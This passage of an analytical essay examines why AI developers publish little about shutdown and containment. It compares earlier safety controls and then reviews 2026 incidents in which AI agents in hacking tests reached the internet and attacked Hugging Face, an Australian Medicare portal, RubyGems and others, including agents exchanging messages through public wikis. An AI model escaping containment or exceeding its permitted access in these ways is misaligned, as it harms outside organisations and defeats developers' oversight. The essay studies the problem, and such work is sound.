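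Even so, few states were ready to distribute tablets to the public before September 2001, according to the National Research Council's *Distribution and Administration of Potassium Iodide* (2004). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had reconsidered the policy several times. After a petition, its staff set out new options in *Proposed Federal Policy Regarding Use of Potassium Iodide After a Severe Accident* (1997). The commission then agreed that the federal government should pay for tablets if states asked, though states would have to store and distribute them, according to the NRC (1998). It later changed its mind, then changed its position again in December 2000 and said that states should consider stockpiling, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC positive on stockpiling KI*. The resulting rule, described in the NRC's *Consideration of Potassium Iodide in Emergency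 Planning*, requires only that states with people living within ten miles of a plant consider the tablets.

Price and doubts about the drug do not easily explain the delay. The NRC (2001) set aside only \$800,000 for initial stockpiles, and every plant's emergency plan already provided tablets for emergency workers. Only Alabama, Arizona and Tennessee supplied them to the public.

In 2001 the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, urged caution about the tablets because he feared they would create a false sense of security, when evacuation would protect people better. Under the danger-signal account, we would expect almost the opposite concern, that a packet of tablets in the kitchen could remind a family that the plant nearby might have an accident. Meserve may also have worried about alarming the public and not admitted it, but his statement suggests that people can object to a visible safeguard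 because it is too reassuring.

Other governments decided differently. A critic of the NRC whose account appears on KI4U, a website that sells the tablets, listed France, Germany, Japan and Canada among the countries that routinely stockpiled them. Some countries delivered them to homes in advance. The US case also provides little evidence of what companies choose in a competitive market, because states and federal officials made the main decisions.

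### Otis cuts the rope

Elisha Otis sold his first safety elevator in 1853 for \$300, but no more sales followed at first and he planned to join the Gold Rush, according to VTDigger (2017). Two unexpected orders changed his mind. If the elevator's hoisting rope broke, a spring in its automatic brake pushed arms into toothed rails on either side and held the platform in place.

In 1854 Otis demonstrated his elevator brake at the Crystal Palace exhibition in New York. In *Elisha Otis' "Improved Elevator"*, published in Elevator World, the historian Lee Gray confirmed from newspapers of the time that Otis rode the platform and occasionally cut the rope. Gray found no evidence for the popular claims that Otis shouted "All safe, gentlemen" and that the showman P. T. Barnum paid for the display.

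Otis had good reason to advertise the brake because customers already knew that ropes broke. Elevator World's *The Other Otis Legend* cites 1848 figures in which failed ropes and chains caused 89 of 415 deaths in a group of British mining areas. A British inventor had designed a very similar safety device in 1807. Otis had sold 118 elevators by December 1859, according to Elevator World's *Elisha Otis at Crystal Palace, Part 2*. His advertisement that month claimed that broken ropes on other makers' hoists had killed ten men in New York within four years, and that no one had died on his.

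The demonstration probably helped sales, but the evidence is limited. Otis's son later recalled that orders began to arrive in June 1854, and nobody knows how many would have come without the demonstration. Gray considers it an important step for the company but not the turning point that most histories describe.

Otis's elevator demonstration also proved less than spectators may have thought. In 1859 a Boston engineer, Albert Betteley, argued in a patent that brakes of this type could fail if the machinery broke somewhere other than the rope. Friction on a broken rope could also keep the arms from engaging until the platform was falling fast enough to destroy them. Otis always cut the rope himself, so his audience saw the brake respond only to a failure he had chosen.

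### Kill switches in electronic trading

A faulty trading program can lose large sums before anyone identifies the problem. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, which required brokers to have automatic controls to block erroneous orders and orders that exceeded preset financial limits. Each broker's chief executive had to certify the controls every year.

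Trading firms had a reason to limit checks on their orders, because each check takes time and they compete to reach the exchange first. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) drew on interviews with more than 30 people and companies in the industry. Most trading firms that built their own systems ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time. Two-thirds of the firms that traded for themselves, and every exchange interviewed, had experienced at least one program running out of control. People at every level of the industry said they were looking to regulators to set good practice.

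The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital lost over \$460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. An old function on that server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which made them malfunction too. Knight had no procedure for halting the system and had not told its staff when to disconnect it from the market.

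Knight had an automatic shutdown control, but only for some strategies in one trading group. When it reviewed its controls to comply with the rule, it mostly listed the ones it had and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. After Knight lost nearly \$7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, it fixed that fault without looking for similar ones. If a law required AI developers to have shutdown controls, they could likewise list their controls and sign a certificate without testing the system most likely to fail.

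The loss was 38 times the \$12 million penalty the SEC later imposed, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to install a better control. It most likely lacked one because nobody there had thought carefully enough about this kind of failure.

Eight weeks after the loss, the Industry Working Group (2012), a coalition of exchanges, brokers and investors, proposed that exchanges automatically cut off any broker whose trading exceeded a set limit. Every broker on the exchanges would have had to take part. Markets Media's *Exchanges bank on kill switches to prevent future trading knightmares* suggested that the exchanges might be hoping to avoid stricter regulation. According to ICE, the exchanges were still seeking agreement on a common kill switch a year later.

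The kill switch that Nasdaq introduced in March 2014 was free but optional, and each broker chose its own limit. If a broker exceeded that limit, the switch cancelled its open orders, and the broker had to explain why it was safe to resume trading. Nasdaq said it had coordinated with other exchanges and did not think they should compete on kill switches. Its filing appeared in the Federal Register beside the SEC's *Notice of Designation of a Longer Period for Commission Action* (2014).

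### Cost or fear of looking dangerous

| Control | Main cost | Who was most at risk | Was the danger already known? | Did firms need to act together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic trigger | About \$500,000 per rig | Workers, coastal communities and the drilling companies | Yes, within the industry | No |
| Phone lock | Probably small | Phone owners | Yes | Partly, since thieves could switch to unprotected brands |
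| Potassium iodide | Small for tablets, more for distribution | People living near the plant | Yes, especially after 1979 | No, each state could decide |
| Elevator brake | Part of a \$300 elevator | People and goods on the platform | Yes | No |
| Trading controls | Slower orders | The trading firm and others in the market | Yes, among professionals | Partly, since a firm with more checks could lose speed |

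Cost better explains the resistance in drilling, and firms' concern about speed, more than money, better explains the missing checks in trading. Neither explains why the United States took so long to stockpile cheap tablets, or why Knight left itself exposed to such a large loss. Officials' fear of complacency and Knight's neglect fit those cases better.

None of the five cases clearly shows that firms or officials held back a control because it would make their product look dangerous. Chen and colleagues' study of recalls, in which investors reacted worse to firms that acted proactively, is stronger evidence for the danger-signal account than any of these cases.

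But they are a weak test of that account because the danger was already familiar in every case. When Otis cut the rope, his audience already knew that ropes could break. If an AI developer staged an agent's escape to demonstrate its containment, many of its customers would be learning of the danger for the first time. A better test would be a case in which competing firms could each decide whether to install a cheap control and customers had not yet heard of the danger.

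Frontier developers probably resemble trading firms most closely in the disadvantages of using a control. Monitoring can slow an agent down, and a false alarm interrupts the service while a rival's continues. But Knight lost its own money, and an escaped agent could mostly harm outsiders. Developers therefore have less reason than Knight did to prepare for a failure, even if customers never treat a shutdown control as a bad sign.

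## What AI developers publish about shutdown and containment

Outsiders have to start with an AI developer's documents to judge how well it has prepared for a runaway agent. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a group whose chief scientist, Steven Adler, used to research safety at OpenAI, graded what five frontier developers had published. Containment plans had the lowest average score of anything it graded, 1.2 out of 5. OpenAI got 3, Google 2 and xAI 1, while Anthropic and Meta got 0.

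According to Scott in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, OpenAI came first mostly because it had paused some of its work after the July breach and described the steps it took. That failure was recent and very public, and OpenAI had to explain its response. The other four developers averaged 0.75. Adler said he was surprised by how little the developers had said about handling a real escape.

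### What a zero means

Guidelight graded published evidence, so a zero means it found no public containment plan, though the company may still have one. Anthropic got a zero two months after it withdrew two models from every customer. It had also let METR attack its internal monitoring for three weeks. Anthropic clearly has some shutdown controls, but it has not published a containment plan.

An outsider should worry more about a developer with no published containment plan if developers that have plans usually publish them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of developers have a plan. If 90% of those developers publish theirs, a developer with no published plan has only a 13% chance of having one. If only a third publish theirs, the chance is 50%, not far below the original 60%. Publication seems to be rare even among developers that have plans, so the lack of a published plan is weaker evidence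 than it may appear that the developer has none.

### Containment compared with openness in general

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators within each area, and the institute averaged their grades. On a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta scored 1.32 and xAI 0.65.

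The table lists Guidelight's containment scores next to the institute's grades in three areas. "Existential safety" includes how a company monitors and controls its own models during internal use.

| Developer | Containment plan, out of 5 | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google | 2 | C | D | B- |
| xAI | 1 | D | F | D |
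| Anthropic | 0 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| Meta | 0 | C- | F | D+ |

Anthropic had the best grades for its safety framework and for sharing information, but it tied for last on containment plans, with a score of zero. Customers therefore could not infer from its general openness that it was also open about containment. The mismatch is partly due to timing. The institute stopped collecting evidence before the July breach and could not credit what OpenAI published afterwards, but the breach does not explain Anthropic's score.

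The leading companies' overall scores had hardly changed since the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. Among the lower-scoring companies, DeepSeek fell from 1.02 to 0.47 and xAI from 1.17 to 0.65. For the first time, xAI did not return the institute's survey, and one of the 37 indicators rewards companies for answering it.

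Expert reviewers disagreed about how to interpret companies' silence. When they graded governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Others pointed out that there were also no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at those companies. The unraveling argument depends on an audience that draws the same bad conclusion from silence, and these reviewers did not all do so.

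The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and customers' use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. The researchers had changed the criteria and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14, so the fall doesn't show how much less any one company disclosed.

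Differences between companies in the same year are more informative. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were more open, and IBM scored 95. Members of the Frontier Model Forum had middling scores. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. However, the index reveals little about shutdown, and a company can be very open about its training data without describing how it would stop an agent.

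### Promises to stop

Safety frameworks are the closest thing most developers have to a public rule about when they would stop. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not specified the capability level at which they would pause development.

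METR found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve frameworks. That is compatible with the finding above because the two use different standards for how specific a condition must be. A company can promise to halt if its safeguards fall short without saying which test result would show that they had. It could then decide for itself whether the evidence required it to halt, and outsiders could not tell whether it had broken its promise.

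SaferAI also calculated that a company could score 52% by adopting the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks. Because the wording is public, drafting these commitments is easier for a company than being held to them. The percentages describe documents from 2025, and several companies have since revised theirs.

Some of those revisions weakened the promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind said in the first version of its framework that it would put development or deployment on hold if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. In the second, it said its response "may involve" a hold, and from the third version on it has made no such commitment. At its most serious threshold, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause even if competitors did not, and made any delay depend partly on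 whether it has a significant lead over them. OpenAI still says it would halt development of a model at its highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without such safeguards.

The revisions suggest that developers have become less willing to commit publicly to stopping anything, although a developer that weakened these promises could still be very quick to shut down a misbehaving agent.

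A shutdown promise also needs someone with the authority to carry it out, and a company would have little time to settle who that is after an agent escapes. In its August 2025 framework, xAI made an unusually direct promise to "fully shut down the relevant system" until it had worked out a more targeted response. But the institute's reviewers found that the company had not defined who makes such decisions and had no advisory or audit body to check them. The reviewers also could not tell which part of Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. At OpenAI, leadership can override the internal safety group.

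### What companies reveal when someone asks

The Future of Life Institute also surveys companies and publishes their answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the 2026 survey. Some of what they disclosed does not appear in their own documents.

Z.ai is the clearest case of a company reporting safety measures that it had not published. It has no published safety framework, and its overall score was 0.88. Yet it told the institute that it has an internal strategy for the risks of highly advanced AI, a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, and a written policy of promptly telling a regulator when testing shows that a model exceeds its limit for acceptable risk. The institute credited it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". An audit of company websites alone would have missed all of this, along with the containment mechanisms that one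 company described only in its survey answers for the 2025 assessment.

When asked about notifying authorities, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Google DeepMind cited a passage in its framework stating an aim to share information with governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk, which leaves the company free to decide otherwise. Z.ai has a weaker public record but gave a firmer answer, describing a duty to notify. However, the institute attributes much of Z.ai's rating to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative.

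OpenAI also acknowledged that outside safety tests had finished only after many of its teams were already using the model. The company gave both answers even though they were unflattering, so developers' documents may omit at least some information because nobody had asked for it.

Survey answers are unverified claims, and the institute says it has to assume companies' official statements are truthful because it cannot check them. Brundage (2026), a paper on auditing whose corresponding author works at AVERI, argues that outsiders across the industry have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

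An accurate answer can also omit important information. OpenAI told the institute that an automated monitor reviews the full record of all its "standard" internal coding agents and alerts staff to suspicious actions. The monitors were off in the evaluations where the July breach began, although a reader might reasonably have concluded from OpenAI's answer that the company was watching its agents. An outsider could have uncovered the gap only by asking which systems were not monitored, and would have had to know enough to ask.

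Outside testers might ask such questions, but they often need the company's permission to publish pre-launch findings. OpenAI told the institute that confidentiality agreements cover these findings and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Google DeepMind said much the same about its own summaries. METR published separately, but only after OpenAI reviewed its text. A developer that let outsiders run a containment drill on similar terms could publish a good result and withhold a bad one, the selective silence that the disclosure models predict.

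### Publishing more than is in place

A developer's documents can also make it look better prepared than it is. When the institute asked companies how much of their safety frameworks they had put into practice, OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. Anthropic and Meta said most of their frameworks were working, and Google DeepMind said its entire framework was.

Google DeepMind's answer is less reassuring than it sounds, because a fully implemented framework is good evidence of shutdown readiness only if it covers shutdown. If the framework doesn't establish who can halt a deployment, the company can implement all of it and still not know who would decide.

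Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two researchers who have written with leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that in many cases AI companies' "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This general judgement does not establish which safeguards each developer lacks, but it is consistent with what happened at OpenAI in July.

### What has changed since August

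After the breach, developers faced more pressure to show they could stop their own systems. On 30 September, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint commitment to "robust internal controls" and independent audits. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were making contingency plans and running scenarios in which an AI system causes havoc.

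If the October report is right, Anthropic is doing at least some of the work for which Guidelight found no evidence in August. But neither the joint commitment nor the reported contingency plans would by themselves raise a company's containment score, because the commitment is a promise to have controls and the plans became public through the press. A hospital could not learn from either how its AI supplier would handle an escaped agent.

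### Why so little is public

Some developers may have nothing to publish. The evidence rules this out for certain companies and certain controls. Anthropic can clearly cut off its customers, and Z.ai has some capacity to respond if its survey answers are true. It is much harder to rule out for containment inside a company, and Chan and Manning's account supports that possibility. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a developer that had never worked out who may shut down its own research agents from one that had worked it out and said nothing.

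Developers have a good security reason to withhold alert thresholds and the details of their monitoring. But they also leave out the title of the person who can order a shutdown and the date of the last drill, which would help an attacker very little. OpenAI published its 30-minute rule for responding to severe alerts, so a developer evidently can describe part of its procedure. Security concerns probably explain why published plans would lack detail, but not why so few plans are published.

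A lawyer told TechCrunch, in a comment that Scott relays, that a very specific promise becomes grounds for a deceptive-marketing claim if the company fails to keep it. Critics can also test a published rule, but not a containment plan that only employees have read. Anthropic's usage rules forbid explicit content, so a researcher could embarrass the company by showing that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced it in response to ten out of ten direct requests. Fear of deceptive-marketing claims would lead companies to set vague thresholds and state aims instead of duties, and the frameworks contain many examples of both.

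Competition could produce the same vagueness. Anthropic defended its weaker pause commitment by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one company alone might be counterproductive. A company that believes this will avoid promising to stop while its rivals continue, regardless of legal advice.

It is also possible that hardly anyone with influence has asked developers for this information. OpenAI's frank survey answers fit this explanation, as does the greater openness of companies that sell to businesses, whose customers have staff to read disclosures. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and still got a zero for its containment plan. Business customers may be asking about data and reliability rather than runaway agents. Apart from customer demand, companies such as IBM may also find it easier to be open because they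 are not competing to build the most capable models and have less to hide from rivals.

A developer might have a shutdown or containment plan but not publish it because of legal caution, competition or lack of demand. It is very hard to tell from published documents which reason applies, because the plan would be missing from them in each case. An auditor who could read the plans in confidence would learn which developers have one, but not why they hadn't published it.

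How developers respond to a direct request from someone powerful may be more revealing. We would expect a specific answer if they had been silent mainly for lack of demand, but generalities if they mainly feared being held to their words. In its August reply to members of Congress, OpenAI said it was still working on automated shutdown, which is informative but leaves very little for anyone to enforce.

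## How AI developers disclosed incidents in 2026

OpenAI sent its letter to Congress after its models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also attacked real organisations, mostly during tests of hacking ability. These incidents are a better test of the disclosure theory than published plans, because outsiders can often see how long a developer knew about a failure before it first told anyone.

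| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing the attacker; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | Anthropic on 30 July |
| Meta model, one company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A news report, which Meta confirmed on 5 August |
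| Google models, three companies | May | End of July | Unclear | A news report, which Google confirmed on 18 September |
| OpenAI model, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | 10–11 September | The Australian government, by 24 September |
| OpenAI agents, RubyGems (a software library) | May | Unclear | Unclear | Outside researchers, mid-September |

No developer is known to have gone public because a law required it. OpenAI said it wanted to help defenders, Anthropic cited OpenAI's example, and Google saw no need to publish. Data breach laws generally apply to the organisation that held the data rather than the one whose software broke in. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but as enacted it counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers some cases where a model deceives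 its developer, but it is unclear whether any of these incidents qualified. Any such report could have stayed confidential.

The hacking itself created the clearer legal risk. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and must keep its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. A developer that admits to an incident may give prosecutors evidence against it.

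### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement about the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

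On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own research systems. On 20 July, its staff found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and learned that Hugging Face's investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement only a day later, on 21 July, but Hugging Face might soon have identified it anyway.

In that first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement did not mention several earlier warnings, which became public in August in a conference talk and then in OpenAI's technical report. In late May, one internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The agents caused an outage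 on 4 July. OpenAI removed the access it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI also took about ten days to shut down the models, even though it controlled the servers. It began stopping the tests soon after the 19 July alert. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of models mainly responsible, and on 25 July the company stopped all remaining training and use of the main model. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed, which shows that a developer can shut down only the copies it knows about, even inside its own network.

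### Not knowing and not telling

A long delay before disclosure can mean that a developer was hiding an incident or had not noticed it. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach. It found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and tests, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI was therefore unaware of the breach for about 58 days, then knew about it for about 26 days before telling the government.

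Anthropic was unaware of its earliest incident for at least 12 weeks, then published six days after finding it. Google learned of its May incidents about two months or more after they happened and did not disclose them for another seven weeks. In all three cases, the developer took longer to learn of the problem than to disclose it afterward. This fits the earlier prediction that developers more often fail to look for a severe weakness than conceal one they have found.

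OpenAI had left its monitors off in the July tests, and Anthropic believed its tests had no internet connection. Strategic ignorance would look much the same as carelessness, and no public evidence shows that anyone at either company chose not to look because of what they might find.

### Whether one disclosure led to the next

The best evidence that one developer's disclosure led to another's comes from Anthropic. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search two days after the announcement and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In the most serious case, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

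Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, so the company probably could have kept quiet for some time. It published anyway and urged other developers to check their own records.

Unraveling is one possible explanation for Anthropic's disclosure. After the Hugging Face breach, customers might have suspected every developer of a similar failure. Anthropic could limit the damage by showing that its own incidents were less alarming, and its post lists several differences from OpenAI's. For example, Anthropic's models had not defeated the barriers meant to contain them, and the newest one stopped when it identified its target as real.

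OpenAI's disclosure in July also made it less plausible for other developers to say that they had never thought to search old test records. A developer that hadn't searched them would then have had to explain why. As in the running example, when fewer developers can plausibly claim ignorance, more of those with bad news have a reason to disclose it.

Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but more followed within a week. By 5 August, OpenAI had described incidents involving its models in tests run by two outside organisations, one of them the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute also published its own report, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarised in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. Agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 19 cases across 122 attempts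 at two hacking challenges. The institute published little more than a week after the most serious problems, which occurred between 25 and 28 July. It has no AI product to sell, and its speed suggests that a careful account need not take months.

### Four developers and one testing firm

Irregular, a security company, ran hacking tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In each case, a setup mistake gave models access to the internet, and the models attacked real organisations. The four developers handled disclosure differently.

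Anthropic published a long account before anyone else had exposed its incidents. OpenAI published a shorter one about a week later. Mann made Meta's case public in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relying on unnamed sources. Meta then issued a brief statement saying that it was investigating and that its model had acted much like other companies' models, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that the story broke a day after Meta launched its first coding agent. Because a leak determined the timing, it is weak evidence of when Meta would have chosen to speak.

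One disclosure can lead to the next by making silence more damaging, as in unraveling, or by making an admission less damaging, as Mukherjee and colleagues found with car recalls. Meta's comparison with other companies suggests the second mechanism, because it let Meta present its incident as a known problem with a contractor's tests. Irregular did the same, calling it the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Both mechanisms would produce a cluster of announcements, so the cluster alone cannot show which was at work.

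Google's case is the hardest to explain by unraveling. Google knew about its three incidents by the end of July, when Anthropic's post was drawing attention to Irregular's tests. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google decided the incidents did not require public disclosure. Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) says that Google confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

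Google's reason for not coming forward was that its models had caused no harm and had stopped each time they detected that they were inside a real company's systems. If so, Google had better news to report than Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. The unraveling theory of disclosure predicts that a firm with better news than its competitors would disclose it.

Google may have stayed silent because few people suspected it had an incident to disclose. On 6 August, about a week after Google learned of its incident, Willison joked that Gemini needed to "catch up on accidentally cyberattacking other companies". He was following these incidents more closely than almost anyone, yet he joked as if Google had had none. Players in the disclosure experiments were similarly too generous to silent senders. Only after the news was out, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security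 testing mishap* that Google had been one of the few developers not to disclose a lapse.

### Whether developers spoke because they expected exposure

Anthropic's incident is the only one in the table that a developer made public first. Hugging Face, journalists, researchers or a government revealed the others first. Developers therefore seem to have disclosed incidents mainly when someone else had already revealed them or was likely to, though there are exceptions.

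OpenAI told the public about its role in the Hugging Face breach one day after discovering it, when Hugging Face was already investigating. It took almost four weeks to report the Medicare breach, which Australia had not noticed. It did so in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, and staff read the email the next day. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the Guardian.

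OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That is a reasonable reason to wait, but OpenAI had released preliminary findings about Hugging Face within a day. Staff may have given the Medicare breach lower priority because it was less serious. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). Even so, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026).

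OpenAI did send the email, however. Australia might never have learned of the breach otherwise, so expected exposure cannot be the whole explanation.

The risk of exposure then grew. By mid-September, a small group of outside researchers had found that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages and attacked RubyGems in May. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that it had also found unauthorised activity by OpenAI's agents in its own records. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

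Those 19 cases fit both explanations. A company might keep publishing incidents because it had committed to searching its records and kept finding more, or because it saw outsiders searching public websites for traces of its agents and wanted to publish first. The dates somewhat favour the second explanation, but OpenAI had begun reviewing its earlier runs before the researchers published anything.

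A developer can also disclose an incident but leave out the most embarrassing part. On 9 October, Anthropic described some of its agents' activity without naming the websites involved. The New York Times then learned from two sources that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. Anthropic may have withheld the name to protect the organisation affected, which is common practice in security reports, but the omission also made the incident sound more ordinary.

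### What OpenAI revealed about its emergency response

Some of OpenAI's disclosures suggest that it was not simply hiding information. Hugging Face could see an attack on its servers, but it could not have known that OpenAI's staff had received a warning on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and also disclosed that it had missed a copy of a model when shutting down the others.

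OpenAI published its full account under pressure. Fortune reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. Fortune also noted that when Hugging Face released a 23-page report a few days later, OpenAI added only seven bullet points to its original statement. By the time the full account appeared on 26 August, members of Congress had asked for information, and METR and Redwood Research had examined some of the evidence. OpenAI could reasonably have expected at least part of the story to become public.

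The 30-minute rule for severe alerts was part of a wider overhaul. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. Responders then have another 30 minutes before they are expected to pause the activity, so an agent could keep running for up to an hour after a monitor first detects the problem.

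OpenAI was still building some basic controls in August. One would end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert, and another would let responders halt every test of a given kind across the company. OpenAI had paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost.

The company said its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they were likely to do well on that case. Detecting a different kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

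The 30-minute rule might not have changed what happened on 27 June. Responders got an alert that day and correctly traced it to a test, but they did not think it was serious enough to stop. The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so its value depends on how OpenAI classifies alerts. The technical report promised clearer criteria but did not include the thresholds.

The new plan also says that OpenAI will decide who coordinates notices to affected organisations, but the published description gives no deadline. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than a week when it published that description, and it told Australia 15 days later. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had since added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately if models use the internet in ways they shouldn't, according to a New York Times report that Willison quotes.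 The monitoring should help OpenAI stop an agent, but it does not commit the company to telling anyone about an incident.

### A review that rivals could read only in part

Most disclosures in 2026 were developers' reports about themselves. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data for the assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

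Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. This is the clearest case in the 2026 record of a developer citing rivals as a reason to withhold safety information, which is the main concern in Ding's model.

The match is imperfect, though, because Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion from which rivals could learn that Anthropic was moving fast. Ding's developer wants to avoid giving that kind of hint. The redactions were more likely meant to protect information about how Anthropic was moving so fast. That may be a good reason to withhold the evidence, but outsiders cannot judge whether all of it was that sensitive.

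METR used its access to produce a separate review, which said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much research had accelerated. Readers who had only the August report would have got the wrong impression. METR's assessment was redacted, but it still gave readers its conclusion and showed how much of the supporting evidence was missing. The assessment concerned the pace of research, so it is not evidence that Anthropic could contain one of its models.

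### The incidents nobody has reported

The table includes only incidents that eventually became public, so it cannot show how many did not. Many of these incidents left traces on other people's systems, which would be true if developers disclosed only when they expected exposure. But these are also the incidents that outsiders can most easily find, whatever the developers' motives.

Even victims are an unreliable source of incident reports, because they may not notice an intrusion. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but Australia and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. If an agent misbehaves only inside its developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it. OpenAI's earlier warnings might have stayed internal if the same kind of activity had not later reached Hugging Face.

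The number of published incidents is a poor way to compare developers. The six runs Anthropic reported were about one in every 23,500 it reviewed, and a developer that never searched would have found none. OpenAI's 19 cases might reflect worse containment than its competitors', a more thorough search or greater willingness to publish.

Testing firms could help identify some undisclosed incidents because they work for several developers. Irregular's records might show whether any other client had the same failure and did not disclose it, but they would not cover the tests that developers run themselves, where the Hugging Face breach began.

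## Policies that would change the incentive to stay silent

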